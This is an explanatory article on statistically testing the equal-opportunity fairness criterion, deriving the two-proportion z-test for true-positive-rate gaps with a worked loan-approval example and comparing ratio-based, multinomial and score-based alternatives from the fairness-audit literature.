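# Testing equal opportunity with a z-test: do a classifier's true-positive rates differ between groups?

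## Equal opportunity and what a test of it decides

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for binary classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. It requires a classifier to have the same true-positive rate in every protected group, meaning every group that shares an attribute, such as sex, race or age, that should not affect decisions. The true-positive rate is the proportion of people truly in the positive class, such as borrowers who would repay, whom the classifier correctly identifies. An auditor can only estimate these rates from a finite sample, and the estimates nearly always differ a little between groups, even when the classifier meets the criterion exactly. She therefore needs a rule for deciding when a difference is more than chance, usually a hypothesis test.

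### One table, two rates

Suppose a bank tries out a new classifier on 300 old loans whose outcomes it already knows. Each borrower has a true label (positive if the borrower repaid) and a predicted label (positive if the classifier would have approved the loan). Cross-tabulating the two labels gives a confusion matrix, one for each group. Take these made-up counts:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
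|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Group 2, repaid | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The borrowers who repaid are the actual positives, 100 in group 1 and 50 in group 2, or $n_1^+ = 100$ and $n_2^+ = 50$. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of them that the classifier predicts positive:

$$\hat p_1 = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80, \qquad \hat p_2 = \frac{34}{50} = 0.68.$$

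The gap between the groups is 0.12. The hats mark estimates from the sample, while $p_1$ and $p_2$ without hats are the rates the classifier would show over the whole population of such borrowers. The calculation excludes defaulters, so it uses only 150 of the bank's 300 records, and group 2's rate is estimated from 50 of those.

The criterion comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the predicted label and $A$ for the group, and say that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

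$$\Pr\{\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1\} = \Pr\{\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1\}.$$

For groups 1 and 2, equal opportunity means $p_1 = p_2$. Hardt and his co-authors think of $Y = 1$ as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan.

Equal opportunity is often discussed alongside two related criteria. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, meaning that the classifier predicts positive for the same share of each whole group, whatever the true labels. Equalized odds requires equal TPRs and also equal false-positive rates, the share of actual negatives that the classifier predicts positive. A classifier can meet demographic parity without meeting equal opportunity, and vice versa. The bank's classifier approves half of each group, so it meets demographic parity in this sample, but it approves borrowers who repaid at a lower rate in group 2 than in group 1. In an admissions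 example from Google's course module *Fairness*, the model accepts 40% of qualified candidates in both groups (14 of 35 in the majority and 6 of 15 in the minority), but its overall acceptance rates are 17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

Hardt and colleagues prefer their criterion to demographic parity largely because a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it. Under demographic parity, a perfect classifier fails whenever one group contains a larger share of actual positives. But equal opportunity ignores everyone who is not an actual positive, so an auditor who checks nothing else will miss that the false-positive rates in the bank's table are 0.20 and 0.32. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, recommends equal opportunity where missed positives do much more harm than extra false positives, and warns that the labels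 may hold little value if they reflect historical bias.

### Why a measured gap is not yet a finding

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because, in the binary case, eight numbers fix the whole joint distribution of group, label and prediction, and one can estimate them very accurately when groups and labels are reasonably balanced. That is fair for a large, balanced dataset, but audits often have much less data. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits reproduce, one comparison of TPRs by race uses 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other.

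Suppose the bank's classifier has a true TPR of 0.76 in both groups, the rate for the two groups together (114 of 150), so that it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. If the bank repeatedly drew samples with 100 and 50 actual positives, the measured gap would vary. It might be 0.03 in one sample and −0.08 in the next. The standard error is the standard deviation of the gap over repeated samples, here about 0.074. A gap of more than 0.1 in either direction would therefore occur in roughly one sample in six. With ten times as many actual positives in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.023, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

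Auditors commonly decide by comparing the gap in TPRs with a fixed cut-off, often 0.1. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. Reclassifying one person changes the TPR by 0.1 in a group with ten actual positives, but the same change takes 1,000 people in a group with 10,000.

Ferrara and colleagues split COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, at random into training and test records 20 times. They trained a classifier on each split and measured the gap between each group's selection rate and everyone else's. For one small group, the gap crossed a cut-off of ±0.1 in about half of the splits, while their own test, which takes group size into account, gave the same result every time. They also found the opposite error on a census income dataset, where a large group's gap stayed under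 0.1 even though the sample was big enough to rule out chance. Some of the variation between splits must come from retraining the classifier rather than from sampling, and these results are for selection rates, not TPRs. But TPRs should vary more, if anything, because they are calculated only from actual positives, and the intervals Ferrara and colleagues computed for equal opportunity were wider.

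Other work supports this. *Access Denied* (2025), on how much data auditors need, reports that cutting the sample by 70% leaves only 68% of fairness estimates inside the full audit's 95% interval, where all of them had been before. The median estimates stayed inside, so the smaller sample added scatter, not bias. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, simulated audits in which they knew which gaps deserved action. Acting on the observed gap alone raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that deserved no action. They then looked at 38 audits of benchmark data. Judged by the gap alone, 32 needed a fix. Once they also weighed the uncertainty and the number of people behind each gap, only 8 of those still did, and 20 of the others needed more data. The right answers for those 38 audits are unknown, so this does not prove that the other 24 verdicts were wrong, but it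 suggests that most of them had weak support.

### The vocabulary of a test

The auditor tests a null hypothesis, here that the gap is zero, $p_1 - p_2 = 0$. If she rejects it, she concludes that the alternative hypothesis is true. In a two-sided test, the alternative is that the TPRs differ in either direction. In a one-sided test, it is that they differ in one specified direction, say $p_1 > p_2$, which suits an auditor who only wants to know whether group 2 fares worse. She has to choose the alternative before she looks at the data, because picking whichever direction the data favour doubles her rate of false alarms.

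The significance level, α, is the probability of a Type I error, which is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. By convention α is usually 0.05, so an auditor who tests many classifiers that all satisfy equal opportunity will wrongly reject the null hypothesis for about one in twenty. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace the significance level to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a decision rule that would control how often errors occur in the long run.

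The p-value, which goes back mainly to Ronald Fisher, is computed from the data. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test are true. In the bank's table, the gap of 0.12 lies 1.62 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.105 and a one-sided p-value of 0.052. The auditor rejects when the p-value is no larger than α, so at the 0.05 level she does not reject on either test, although the gap exceeds 0.1. If the bank had found the same two rates among 1,000 and 500 actual positives, the p-value would be below one in a million.

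The phrase "every other assumption" matters in that definition. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, that the sampling went wrong, or that somebody ran several analyses and reported the most striking one. Rejecting the null hypothesis is therefore evidence of a violation of equal opportunity, from a procedure with a known error rate when its assumptions hold. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, put it too strongly when they write that rejection implies a violation.

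A confidence interval gives more information than the decision to reject or not. The 95% interval for the gap contains roughly the values that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would not reject, and over many valid samples 95% of such intervals contain the true gap. For the bank, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 0.25. (The standard error here is 0.077 instead of 0.074 because the interval does not assume that the two TPRs are equal.) The interval has to be for the gap itself, because the two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the test rejects equality. Greenland and colleagues give an example of overlapping intervals where the p-value for the difference is 0.03.

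Intervals also show which verdicts could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models under different numerical settings and compared the pass-fail verdicts at a cut-off of 0.05. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the cut-off changed, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The paper made this comparison after the fact, and many of the verdicts share records, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

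Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a gap of a stated size exists. Suppose the auditor, while planning, wants to detect a gap between true TPRs of 0.80 and 0.68. With 100 and 50 actual positives, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level has a power of about 37%, so she would miss the gap more often than not. For TPRs of 0.80 and 0.75, the power is about 11%. Missing a real gap is a Type II error, and guarding against false alarms can easily make such errors more frequent. In simulations by Fan and Wang, a rule that relied on statistical precision alone reduced false alarms from 37% to 23% but raised the share of actionable gaps missed from 16% to 45%.

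### What failing to reject does not show

The bank's auditor did not reject the null hypothesis, but this does not show that the classifier satisfies equal opportunity. The p-value of 0.105 also does not mean there is a 10% chance that it does, because the calculation assumes that the true gap is zero. She has learned only that a gap of 0.12 in a sample this size would not be very surprising if the true gap were zero, and that it would be even less surprising if the true gap were 0.1 or 0.15.

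With the 43 and 31 readmissions from the earlier example and TPRs near one half, the observed gap would have to reach about 0.23 before a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejected equal TPRs. A hospital could therefore pass the test with a classifier that serves one group far worse than the other, and less data would make passing even easier.

People often take a non-significant result to show that there is no effect, although a conventional p-value can provide evidence only against the null hypothesis, never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed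 a real one. A review by Lytsy and colleagues, covering 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, found misreadings of p-values and intervals even among people with a substantial statistical education.

### Three views of the same table

On the large-sample view, the auditor should run a z-test on the bank's counts. The test divides the observed gap in true-positive rates by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues derive this test for equal opportunity, on the condition that the number of actual positives grows large in both groups.

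Some argue that 50 actual positives may be too few for the large-sample z-test. Ferrara and colleagues accept the test only when each of the four counts in a comparison (true positives and false negatives in each group) is at least 30. Two of the bank's counts, 80, 20, 34 and 16, fall below 30, so under this rule the auditor should use a Bayesian calculation instead. Others would have her use an exact test or resample the data.

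On the tolerance view, an auditor should test whether the gap between two TPRs is larger than a tolerance, the largest gap she is prepared to accept. Hardly anyone expects two TPRs to be exactly equal, so a test of exact equality mostly measures how much data she collected. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends that auditors fix and justify the tolerance before they inspect the results, and that they allow for an inconclusive outcome. The bank's interval runs from −0.03 to 0.27, so with a tolerance of 0.05 its result would be inconclusive.

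## The large-sample view: deriving the z-test

The bank's auditor compared her gap of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.074. On the large-sample view, that standard error and the normal distribution used with it follow from the central limit theorem. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give the full derivation in an appendix. Their paper is mostly about the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. They treat a classifier as fair when both groups have the same Shapley value. With two groups, the difference between the Shapley values is a fixed multiple of the gap between the TPRs (twice the gap, in their main case). This multiple cancels when they divide the difference by its standard error, so, as they note, their test is the standard one for comparing two proportions.

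### The true-positive rate as a ratio of two averages

Take one group $g$ with $n_g$ records in the evaluation data. For record $i$, let $J_i$ be 1 if the person is an actual positive and 0 otherwise. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the person is an actual positive and the classifier also predicts positive, and 0 otherwise. Each record then has one of three pairs of values:

| Record | $J_i$ | $I_i$ |
|---|---|---|
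| Actual negative | 0 | 0 |
| False negative | 1 | 0 |
| True positive | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the numbers of true positives and actual positives by $n_g$ leaves their ratio, the estimated TPR, unchanged and turns each of them into an average:

$$\hat p_g = \frac{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_i I_i}{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_i J_i} = \frac{\hat\alpha_g}{\hat\gamma_g}.$$

The numerator estimates $\alpha_g$, the share of the whole group who are true positives. This $\alpha_g$ is unrelated to the significance level α. The denominator estimates $\gamma_g$, the share of the group who are actual positives. The true TPR is $p_g = \alpha_g / \gamma_g$. In the bank's group 1, with 200 records, the two averages are 0.40 and 0.50, and their ratio is 0.80.

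By the law of large numbers, both averages converge to their true values as the sample grows, so $\hat p_g$ converges to $p_g$ as long as the group contains some actual positives ($\gamma_g > 0$). To work out how far off the estimate is likely to be in a sample of 200, an auditor also needs the central limit theorem. If many independent records are drawn from the same distribution, their average is approximately normal around the true mean, whatever the distribution's shape, as long as its variance is finite. The variance of the average is the variance of a single record divided by the number of records.

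The theorem does not apply directly to the TPR, because a ratio of two averages is not itself an average. But it does apply to the two averages taken as a pair:

$$\sqrt{n_g}\left[\begin{pmatrix}\hat\gamma_g\\ \hat\alpha_g\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}\gamma_g\\ \alpha_g\end{pmatrix}\right] \xrightarrow{d} \mathcal N(0, \Sigma_g), \qquad \Sigma_g = \begin{pmatrix}\gamma_g(1-\gamma_g) & \alpha_g(1-\gamma_g)\\ \alpha_g(1-\gamma_g) & \alpha_g(1-\alpha_g)\end{pmatrix}.$$

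The arrow means the distribution of the left-hand side approaches the one on the right as $n_g$ grows. Errors in an average shrink like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so multiplying by $\sqrt{n_g}$ keeps their typical size steady.

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$ are the variances of $J_i$ and $I_i$. Both variables are either 0 or 1, so each variance has the form $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the variable is 1. The off-diagonal entry is their covariance, the mean of the product minus the product of the means. Since $I_i$ can be 1 only when $J_i$ is 1, the product $I_iJ_i$ equals $I_i$, and the covariance is $\alpha_g - \alpha_g\gamma_g = \alpha_g(1-\gamma_g)$. It is positive because samples with more actual positives tend to contain more true positives.

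### From the averages to their ratio

The delta method extends the normal approximation from the pair of averages to any smooth function of them. Close to the true values, a smooth function is nearly linear, and a linear function of normal variables is normal. So the auditor needs only the slopes of the function at the true values. Here the function is $f(\gamma, \alpha) = \alpha/\gamma$, and its gradient, the vector of slopes, is

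$$\nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} -\alpha_g/\gamma_g^2 \\ 1/\gamma_g \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of $\sqrt{n_g}(\hat p_g - p_g)$ in large samples is $\nabla f^\top \Sigma_g \nabla f$. Multiplying out gives three terms, one from each variance and one from the covariance:

$$\frac{\alpha_g^2}{\gamma_g^4}\,\gamma_g(1-\gamma_g) \;-\; \frac{2\alpha_g}{\gamma_g^3}\,\alpha_g(1-\gamma_g) \;+\; \frac{1}{\gamma_g^2}\,\alpha_g(1-\alpha_g) \;=\; \frac{\alpha_g(1-\alpha_g)}{\gamma_g^2} - \frac{\alpha_g^2(1-\gamma_g)}{\gamma_g^3}.$$

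Substituting $\alpha_g = p_g\gamma_g$ simplifies this to

$$\frac{p_g(1-p_g\gamma_g) - p_g^2(1-\gamma_g)}{\gamma_g} = \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{\gamma_g}.$$

For the bank's group 1, $\gamma_1 = 0.50$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.40$, so the gradient is $(-1.6,\ 2)$ and the three terms are 0.64, −1.28 and 0.96. They sum to 0.32, which equals $0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.5$. Dividing 0.32 by the 200 records and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.04 for group 1's TPR.

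The middle term is too large to leave out. If the auditor treated the denominator as a known constant and allowed only for chance variation in the number of true positives, she would keep only the 0.96 and get a standard error of 0.069, more than 70% too large. Much of the variation in the number of true positives comes from variation in the number of actual positives, and dividing by the number of actual positives removes that part.

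The linear approximation also shows which records matter. Written out record by record, it is

$$\hat p_g - p_g \approx \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_i \frac{I_i - p_g J_i}{\gamma_g}.$$

An actual negative contributes zero to this sum, a true positive contributes $(1-p_g)/\gamma_g$, and a false negative contributes $-p_g/\gamma_g$. So the 100 defaulters in group 1 add nothing to the estimate or its error, even though the calculation began with every record in the group.

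### The number of positives is random

The formula so far contains $n_g\gamma_g$, the expected number of actual positives, which the auditor does not know. She does know $n_g^+$, the number she found. The ratio $n_g^+/(n_g\gamma_g)$ converges to 1, and Slutsky's lemma allows her to multiply by a factor that converges to 1 without changing the limiting distribution. She can therefore swap one for the other:

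$$\hat p_g \;\approx\; \mathcal N\!\left(p_g,\ \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g^+}\right).$$

We can derive this variance more briefly by treating the true labels as fixed, so that $n_g^+$ is a constant. The classifier then predicts positive for each actual positive with probability $p_g$, independently of the others, so the count of true positives is binomial with variance $n_g^+p_g(1-p_g)$. The TPR is this count divided by $n_g^+$, so its variance is exactly $p_g(1-p_g)/n_g^+$ at any sample size.

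The delta method is still useful because the number of repaid loans was not fixed when the bank drew its sample. The bank took 200 loans from group 1 and happened to find 100 that the borrowers had repaid, but another draw could easily have contained 93 or 108. An auditor might reasonably worry that this adds uncertainty the binomial formula misses. The delta method accounts for the random count and gives the same variance as the binomial formula.

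The two calculations agree because the number of positives affects the precision of $\hat p_g$ but not its expected value, which is $p_g$ whether there are 93 positives or 108. The variance over all possible samples is therefore $p_g(1-p_g)$ times the average of $1/n_g^+$. For 200 records of which half are positive on average, this average exceeds $1/100$ by only about half a percent, and the excess vanishes as the sample grows. If anything, the auditor should prefer the version with $n_g^+$, since it reflects the precision of the sample she has.

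Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, derive the same variance from the same two theorems. They write the variance as TPR(1 − TPR) divided by the prevalence, their word for $\gamma_g$. They use it to plan audits before any data exist, when the version with $\gamma_g$ is useful because $n_g^+$ is still unknown.

### The gap and its two standard errors

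The auditor wants to test the difference $\hat p_1 - \hat p_2$, whose variance is the sum of the two estimates' variances if the estimates are independent. No borrower belongs to both groups, and the records are independent of each other. Once the group memberships and labels are fixed, the two TPRs therefore depend on separate sets of independent predictions, so they are independent.

If the bank draws 300 loans at random from its whole portfolio, the group sizes are dependent, because a sample with more borrowers from group 1 must have fewer from group 2. The covariance of the estimated TPRs is still zero, because each has the same expected value whatever the group sizes are. Singh and colleagues avoid the dependence between group sizes by sampling each group separately.

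The gap is therefore approximately normal, with mean $p_1 - p_2$ and variance

$$\sum_{g=1}^{2} \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g^+}.$$

The true TPRs in this formula are unknown, and there are two natural ways to fill them in. Using each group's own estimate gives the separate standard error:

$$SE_{\text{sep}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1^+} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2^+}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, however, both groups have the same TPR, and the auditor can estimate that one rate from all the actual positives together. The pooled TPR is the total number of true positives over the total number of actual positives,

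$$\hat p = \frac{n_1^+\hat p_1 + n_2^+\hat p_2}{n_1^+ + n_2^+},$$

and it gives the pooled standard error:

$$SE_{\text{pool}} = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1^+}+\frac{1}{n_2^+}\right)}.$$

For the bank, the pooled formula gives the standard error of 0.074 used in the test, and the separate formula gives the 0.077 used in the confidence interval. When equal opportunity holds, both formulas estimate the same quantity, and Slutsky's lemma justifies dividing by either. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use the pooled formula, while Singh and colleagues add the two groups' variances.

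### The rejection rule and its conditions

The z-statistic is the observed gap divided by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

$$Z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{SE_{\text{pool}}} \xrightarrow{d} \mathcal N(0,1).$$

If equal opportunity holds, $Z$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when $|Z|$ exceeds $z_{1-\alpha/2}$, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $1-\alpha/2$. For α = 0.05, that value is 1.96. She halves α because, in a two-sided test, a large gap in either direction leads to rejection. A one-sided test puts all of α on one side, which lowers the critical value to 1.645.

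The bank's $Z$ of 1.62 falls short of both critical values. Equivalently, multiplying the standard error by 1.96 shows that, with this pooled TPR and these group sizes, a gap has to exceed 0.145 for the two-sided test to reject equality.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues prove the result under four conditions. The first is that the classifier is fixed before the evaluation starts and that the evaluation records are independent of the data used to train it. If the bank had trained its classifier on the same 300 loans, the predictions would partly reflect the outcomes of those loans, and each prediction would depend on all the other records. Choosing the approval cut-off on the evaluation data would cause a similar problem. The condition also means that the test applies only to the classifier being evaluated. If the bank retrains, the new classifier has its own TPRs and needs its own test.

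The evaluation records must also be independent draws from the same distribution. The central limit theorem for the pair of averages, the binomial argument, and the independence of the two groups' estimates all rely on this. Including several loans to the same borrower would violate the independence assumption.

The number of actual positives in each group must also approach a fixed, non-zero share of the total sample. This rules out an evaluation in which group 1 grows to a million records while group 2 stays at 20 actual positives. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, since the binomial argument only requires both numbers of actual positives to become large, even if one grows much faster than the other. The theorem doesn't give a minimum sample size, because it describes only the limit.

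Finally, the common TPR must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the classifier approved every borrower in both groups who repaid, the gap and the pooled standard error would be zero, so $Z$ would be undefined. The approximation is also poor when the TPR is close to 0 or 1 and the groups are small.

The same derivation works for other rates, with $n_g^+$ replaced by a different count from each group. For false-positive rates, the count is the number of actual negatives. For selection rates, it is the size of the group. For precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, it is the number of predicted positives.

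### Testing the ratio instead of the difference

Equal opportunity holds when the difference between the groups' TPRs is zero, or equivalently when their ratio is one. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, use the ratio. Ratios are familiar from the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's rate as a warning sign. Besse and colleagues objected that researchers reported such ratios without any measure of error, or with intervals from resampling.

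One of their examples, from a German credit dataset, shows why the error matters. The ratio of two groups' rates of getting credit is 0.77, below the four-fifths line, but the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data do not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) make the same case for intervals in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, a longer tutorial that uses census data.

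The method for TPRs is again the central limit theorem followed by the delta method, but with four averages instead of two. In the notation of the 2018 paper, the groups are 0 and 1, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of *all* records that are true positives in each group (so they are not TPRs), and $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the shares of all records that are actual positives in each group. The ratio of TPRs is then

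$$R = \frac{p_0/r_0}{p_1/r_1} = \frac{p_0\, r_1}{p_1\, r_0}.$$

To get its variance, Besse and colleagues need the covariance matrix of four indicators, in the order true positive in group 0, true positive in group 1, actual positive in group 0 and actual positive in group 1. Two entries of the matrix in their Theorem 3.2 appear to be misprints. The correct matrix, with dots for the entries below the diagonal, which mirror those above it, is

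$$\Sigma_4 = \begin{pmatrix} p_0(1-p_0) & -p_0p_1 & p_0(1-r_0) & -p_0r_1\\ \cdot & p_1(1-p_1) & -p_1r_0 & p_1(1-r_1)\\ \cdot & \cdot & r_0(1-r_0) & -r_0r_1\\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & r_1(1-r_1)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The paper gives the covariance of the two true-positive indicators as $-p_0r_1$, but the correct value is $-p_0p_1$. It gives the covariance of a true positive in group 0 with an actual positive in group 1 as $+p_0r_1$, but the sign should be negative. Nobody is in both groups, so the product of an indicator for group 0 and an indicator for group 1 is always zero, and their covariance must be minus the product of their probabilities. The paper's matrix for selection rates, one theorem earlier, follows this pattern. The same errors recur in the proof of Theorem 3.2 and in the theorem after it.

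Anyone who copies the printed matrix into code will get a variance that is too large, whatever the counts. With the bank's group 2 as group 0, $R$ = 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. The corrected matrix gives a standard error of 0.093 and a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.03, while the printed one gives 0.139 and an interval from 0.58 to 1.12. More data does not fix the error, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate. An auditor who used the printed matrix would raise fewer false alarms than she intended and miss more real gaps.

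The paper's definition of the ratio also mistakenly divides by each group's share of actual positives after already conditioning on being an actual positive. The estimator in the theorem does not have this mistake.

Even with the right matrix, the result of a test based on the ratio depends on which group's TPR is in the numerator. With group 2 on top, the ratio is 0.85, which is 1.62 standard errors below one, almost the same as the bank's $Z$. With group 1 on top, the ratio is 1.18 and its standard error is 0.128, which puts it only 1.37 standard errors above one. Swapping the groups therefore raises the two-sided p-value from 0.106 to 0.169 on the same data. The discrepancy disappears in large samples, but the difference in TPRs avoids it at any sample size, because swapping the groups only changes the sign of the difference.

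### A general theorem for counts

Ferrara and colleagues reach the variance by a route that makes such slips less likely. Besse and colleagues use overlapping events, since every true positive is also an actual positive, and each pair of events needs its own covariance. Ferrara and colleagues instead sort the records into cells that do not overlap, so that each record falls into exactly one. The counts then have a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes. If the cells have probabilities $\mathbf q = (q_1, \dots, q_k)$, the covariance matrix for a single record is always

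$$\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(\mathbf q) - \mathbf q\mathbf q^\top,$$

with $q_i(1-q_i)$ on the diagonal and $-q_iq_j$ everywhere else. Their theorem then covers any fairness measure $\phi$ that is a smooth function of the cell probabilities. With $V$ for the gradient of $\phi$, the estimate from $n$ records is approximately normal with variance $V^\top\Sigma V/n$, provided that this variance is not zero.

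For equal opportunity they look only at actual positives, and use four cells: false negatives in the group of interest, true positives in that group, false negatives among everyone else and true positives among everyone else. The measure is

$$\phi(q_1,q_2,q_3,q_4) = \frac{q_2}{q_1+q_2} - \frac{q_4}{q_3+q_4}.$$

(In their printed definition of the equal-opportunity gap, both terms refer to the same group, which would make it zero. The function $\phi$ is correct.)

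It takes only a few lines to confirm that this agrees with the earlier derivation. Let $w_1 = q_1+q_2$ be the first group's share of the actual positives, and $p_1$ its TPR, so that $q_1 = (1-p_1)w_1$ and $q_2 = p_1w_1$. The slopes of $\phi$ for these two cells are $-p_1/w_1$ and $(1-p_1)/w_1$. Weighted by the cell probabilities, they cancel, as do the two slopes for everyone else. The $\mathbf q\mathbf q^\top$ part of the covariance matrix therefore contributes nothing, and what is left is the sum of each cell's probability times its squared slope:

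$$V^\top\Sigma V = \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{w_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{w_2}.$$

Dividing by the total number of actual positives turns $w_1$ and $w_2$ into $n_1^+$ and $n_2^+$, and gives the square of the separate standard error. The divisor must be the number of actual positives, not the number of records, because the cell probabilities are conditional on a positive label. An auditor who divided by all 300 of the bank's loans would get a standard error of 0.055 instead of 0.077, and would wrongly reject equal opportunity.

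The theorem is useful mainly because it is general. To test a different measure based on the confusion matrix, the auditor changes $\phi$ and the cells, but the covariance matrix keeps its form.

### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and predict positive when it passes a threshold. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) tests the scores directly. Its null hypothesis, probabilistic equal opportunity, is that the average score among actual positives is the same in both groups. The paper develops the test for logistic classifiers, in which the score is a smooth S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features.

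Their test measures how much the data would have to change for the classifier to become fair. It lets each person's features change but holds group and label fixed. It finds the smallest change, measured by total squared distance, that makes the two average scores equal. The square root of the average squared distance per record is a Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport of how far apart two distributions are. Only the features of actual positives need to change, and they move in opposite directions in the two groups.

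If the null hypothesis is true, the number of records times the squared distance approaches a scaled chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The auditor estimates the scaling constant from the data and rejects the null when the statistic exceeds the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scaled distribution. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard normal variable, and in large samples near the null the squared distance is proportional to the squared gap in average scores. The test should therefore give nearly the same result as a two-sided z-test on average scores. The transport calculation also describes the smallest change that would make the classifier fair, which may help explain a rejection.

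Equal average scores do not guarantee equal TPRs. Suppose every actual positive in group 1 has a score of 0.6, while in group 2 half have 0.9 and half have 0.3. The average is 0.6 in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.5 the TPR is 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. Taskesen and colleagues chose average scores partly for mathematical convenience, because the jump in a classifier's output at a hard threshold makes the limiting distribution of their distance much harder to find. In an example with two features, they show that the classifiers with nearly equal average scores are largely the ones with nearly equal TPRs, which is some reassurance for simple logistic models. But applicants experience the decisions rather than the scores, and the z-test measures the right quantity for an auditor interested in decisions.

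Taskesen and colleagues accept that plain equal opportunity has a simpler test. They suggest Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, adjusted for the random sample size. For zero-one data, Welch's statistic is nearly the same as the gap divided by its separate standard error, and the delta method shows that in large samples the random number of positives requires no further adjustment. Their stronger argument concerns equalized odds, which requires two equalities that their method tests jointly. But the z-test extends to this case more easily than they suggest. The TPR gap comes from actual positives and the false-positive gap from actual negatives, so the two gaps are uncorrelated. An auditor can therefore add their squared z-statistics and compare the sum with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

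### The case for the z-test

The best argument for the large-sample view is that the test is a single formula with four inputs: the number of true positives and the number of actual positives in each group. An outsider can check a published audit with a calculator, without access to the model or individual records. Auditors can also rearrange the formula to estimate beforehand how many records they will need.

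It requires no resampling either. This saves little time for a single gap in TPRs, since a computer can resample four counts thousands of times in a moment, but it saves more for complicated statistics. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also test how much each feature contributes to the gap. On census data, their formula took about 8 minutes for five versions of the test together. The bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many resampled datasets, took between 78 and 99 minutes for each version. The same features mattered under both methods.

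The test also accounts for the size of the groups, which a fixed cut-off does not. The table assumes a common TPR of 0.76, as in the bank's pooled data, and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The last column shows how often, under the normal approximation, a cut-off of 0.1 would flag a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

| Actual positives, group 1 | Actual positives, group 2 | Standard error | Gap needed to reject | False alarms with a 0.1 cut-off |
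|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.074 | 0.145 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.061 | 0.119 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 | practically none |

The auditor still has to choose α, and 0.05 is as much a convention as 0.1 is. But α is the rate of false alarms she is willing to accept in every row, while a fixed 0.1 cut-off gives a rate that changes from row to row. In the second row, collecting a hundred times as many actual positives from group 1 lowers the necessary gap only from 0.145 to 0.119, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 people in group 2.

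## The small-group view: exact, resampling and Bayesian tests

The groups an auditor worries about most are often the smallest. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that groups shrink quickly when an audit splits people by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age. An equal-opportunity audit reduces the sample further because it uses only the actual positives in each group.

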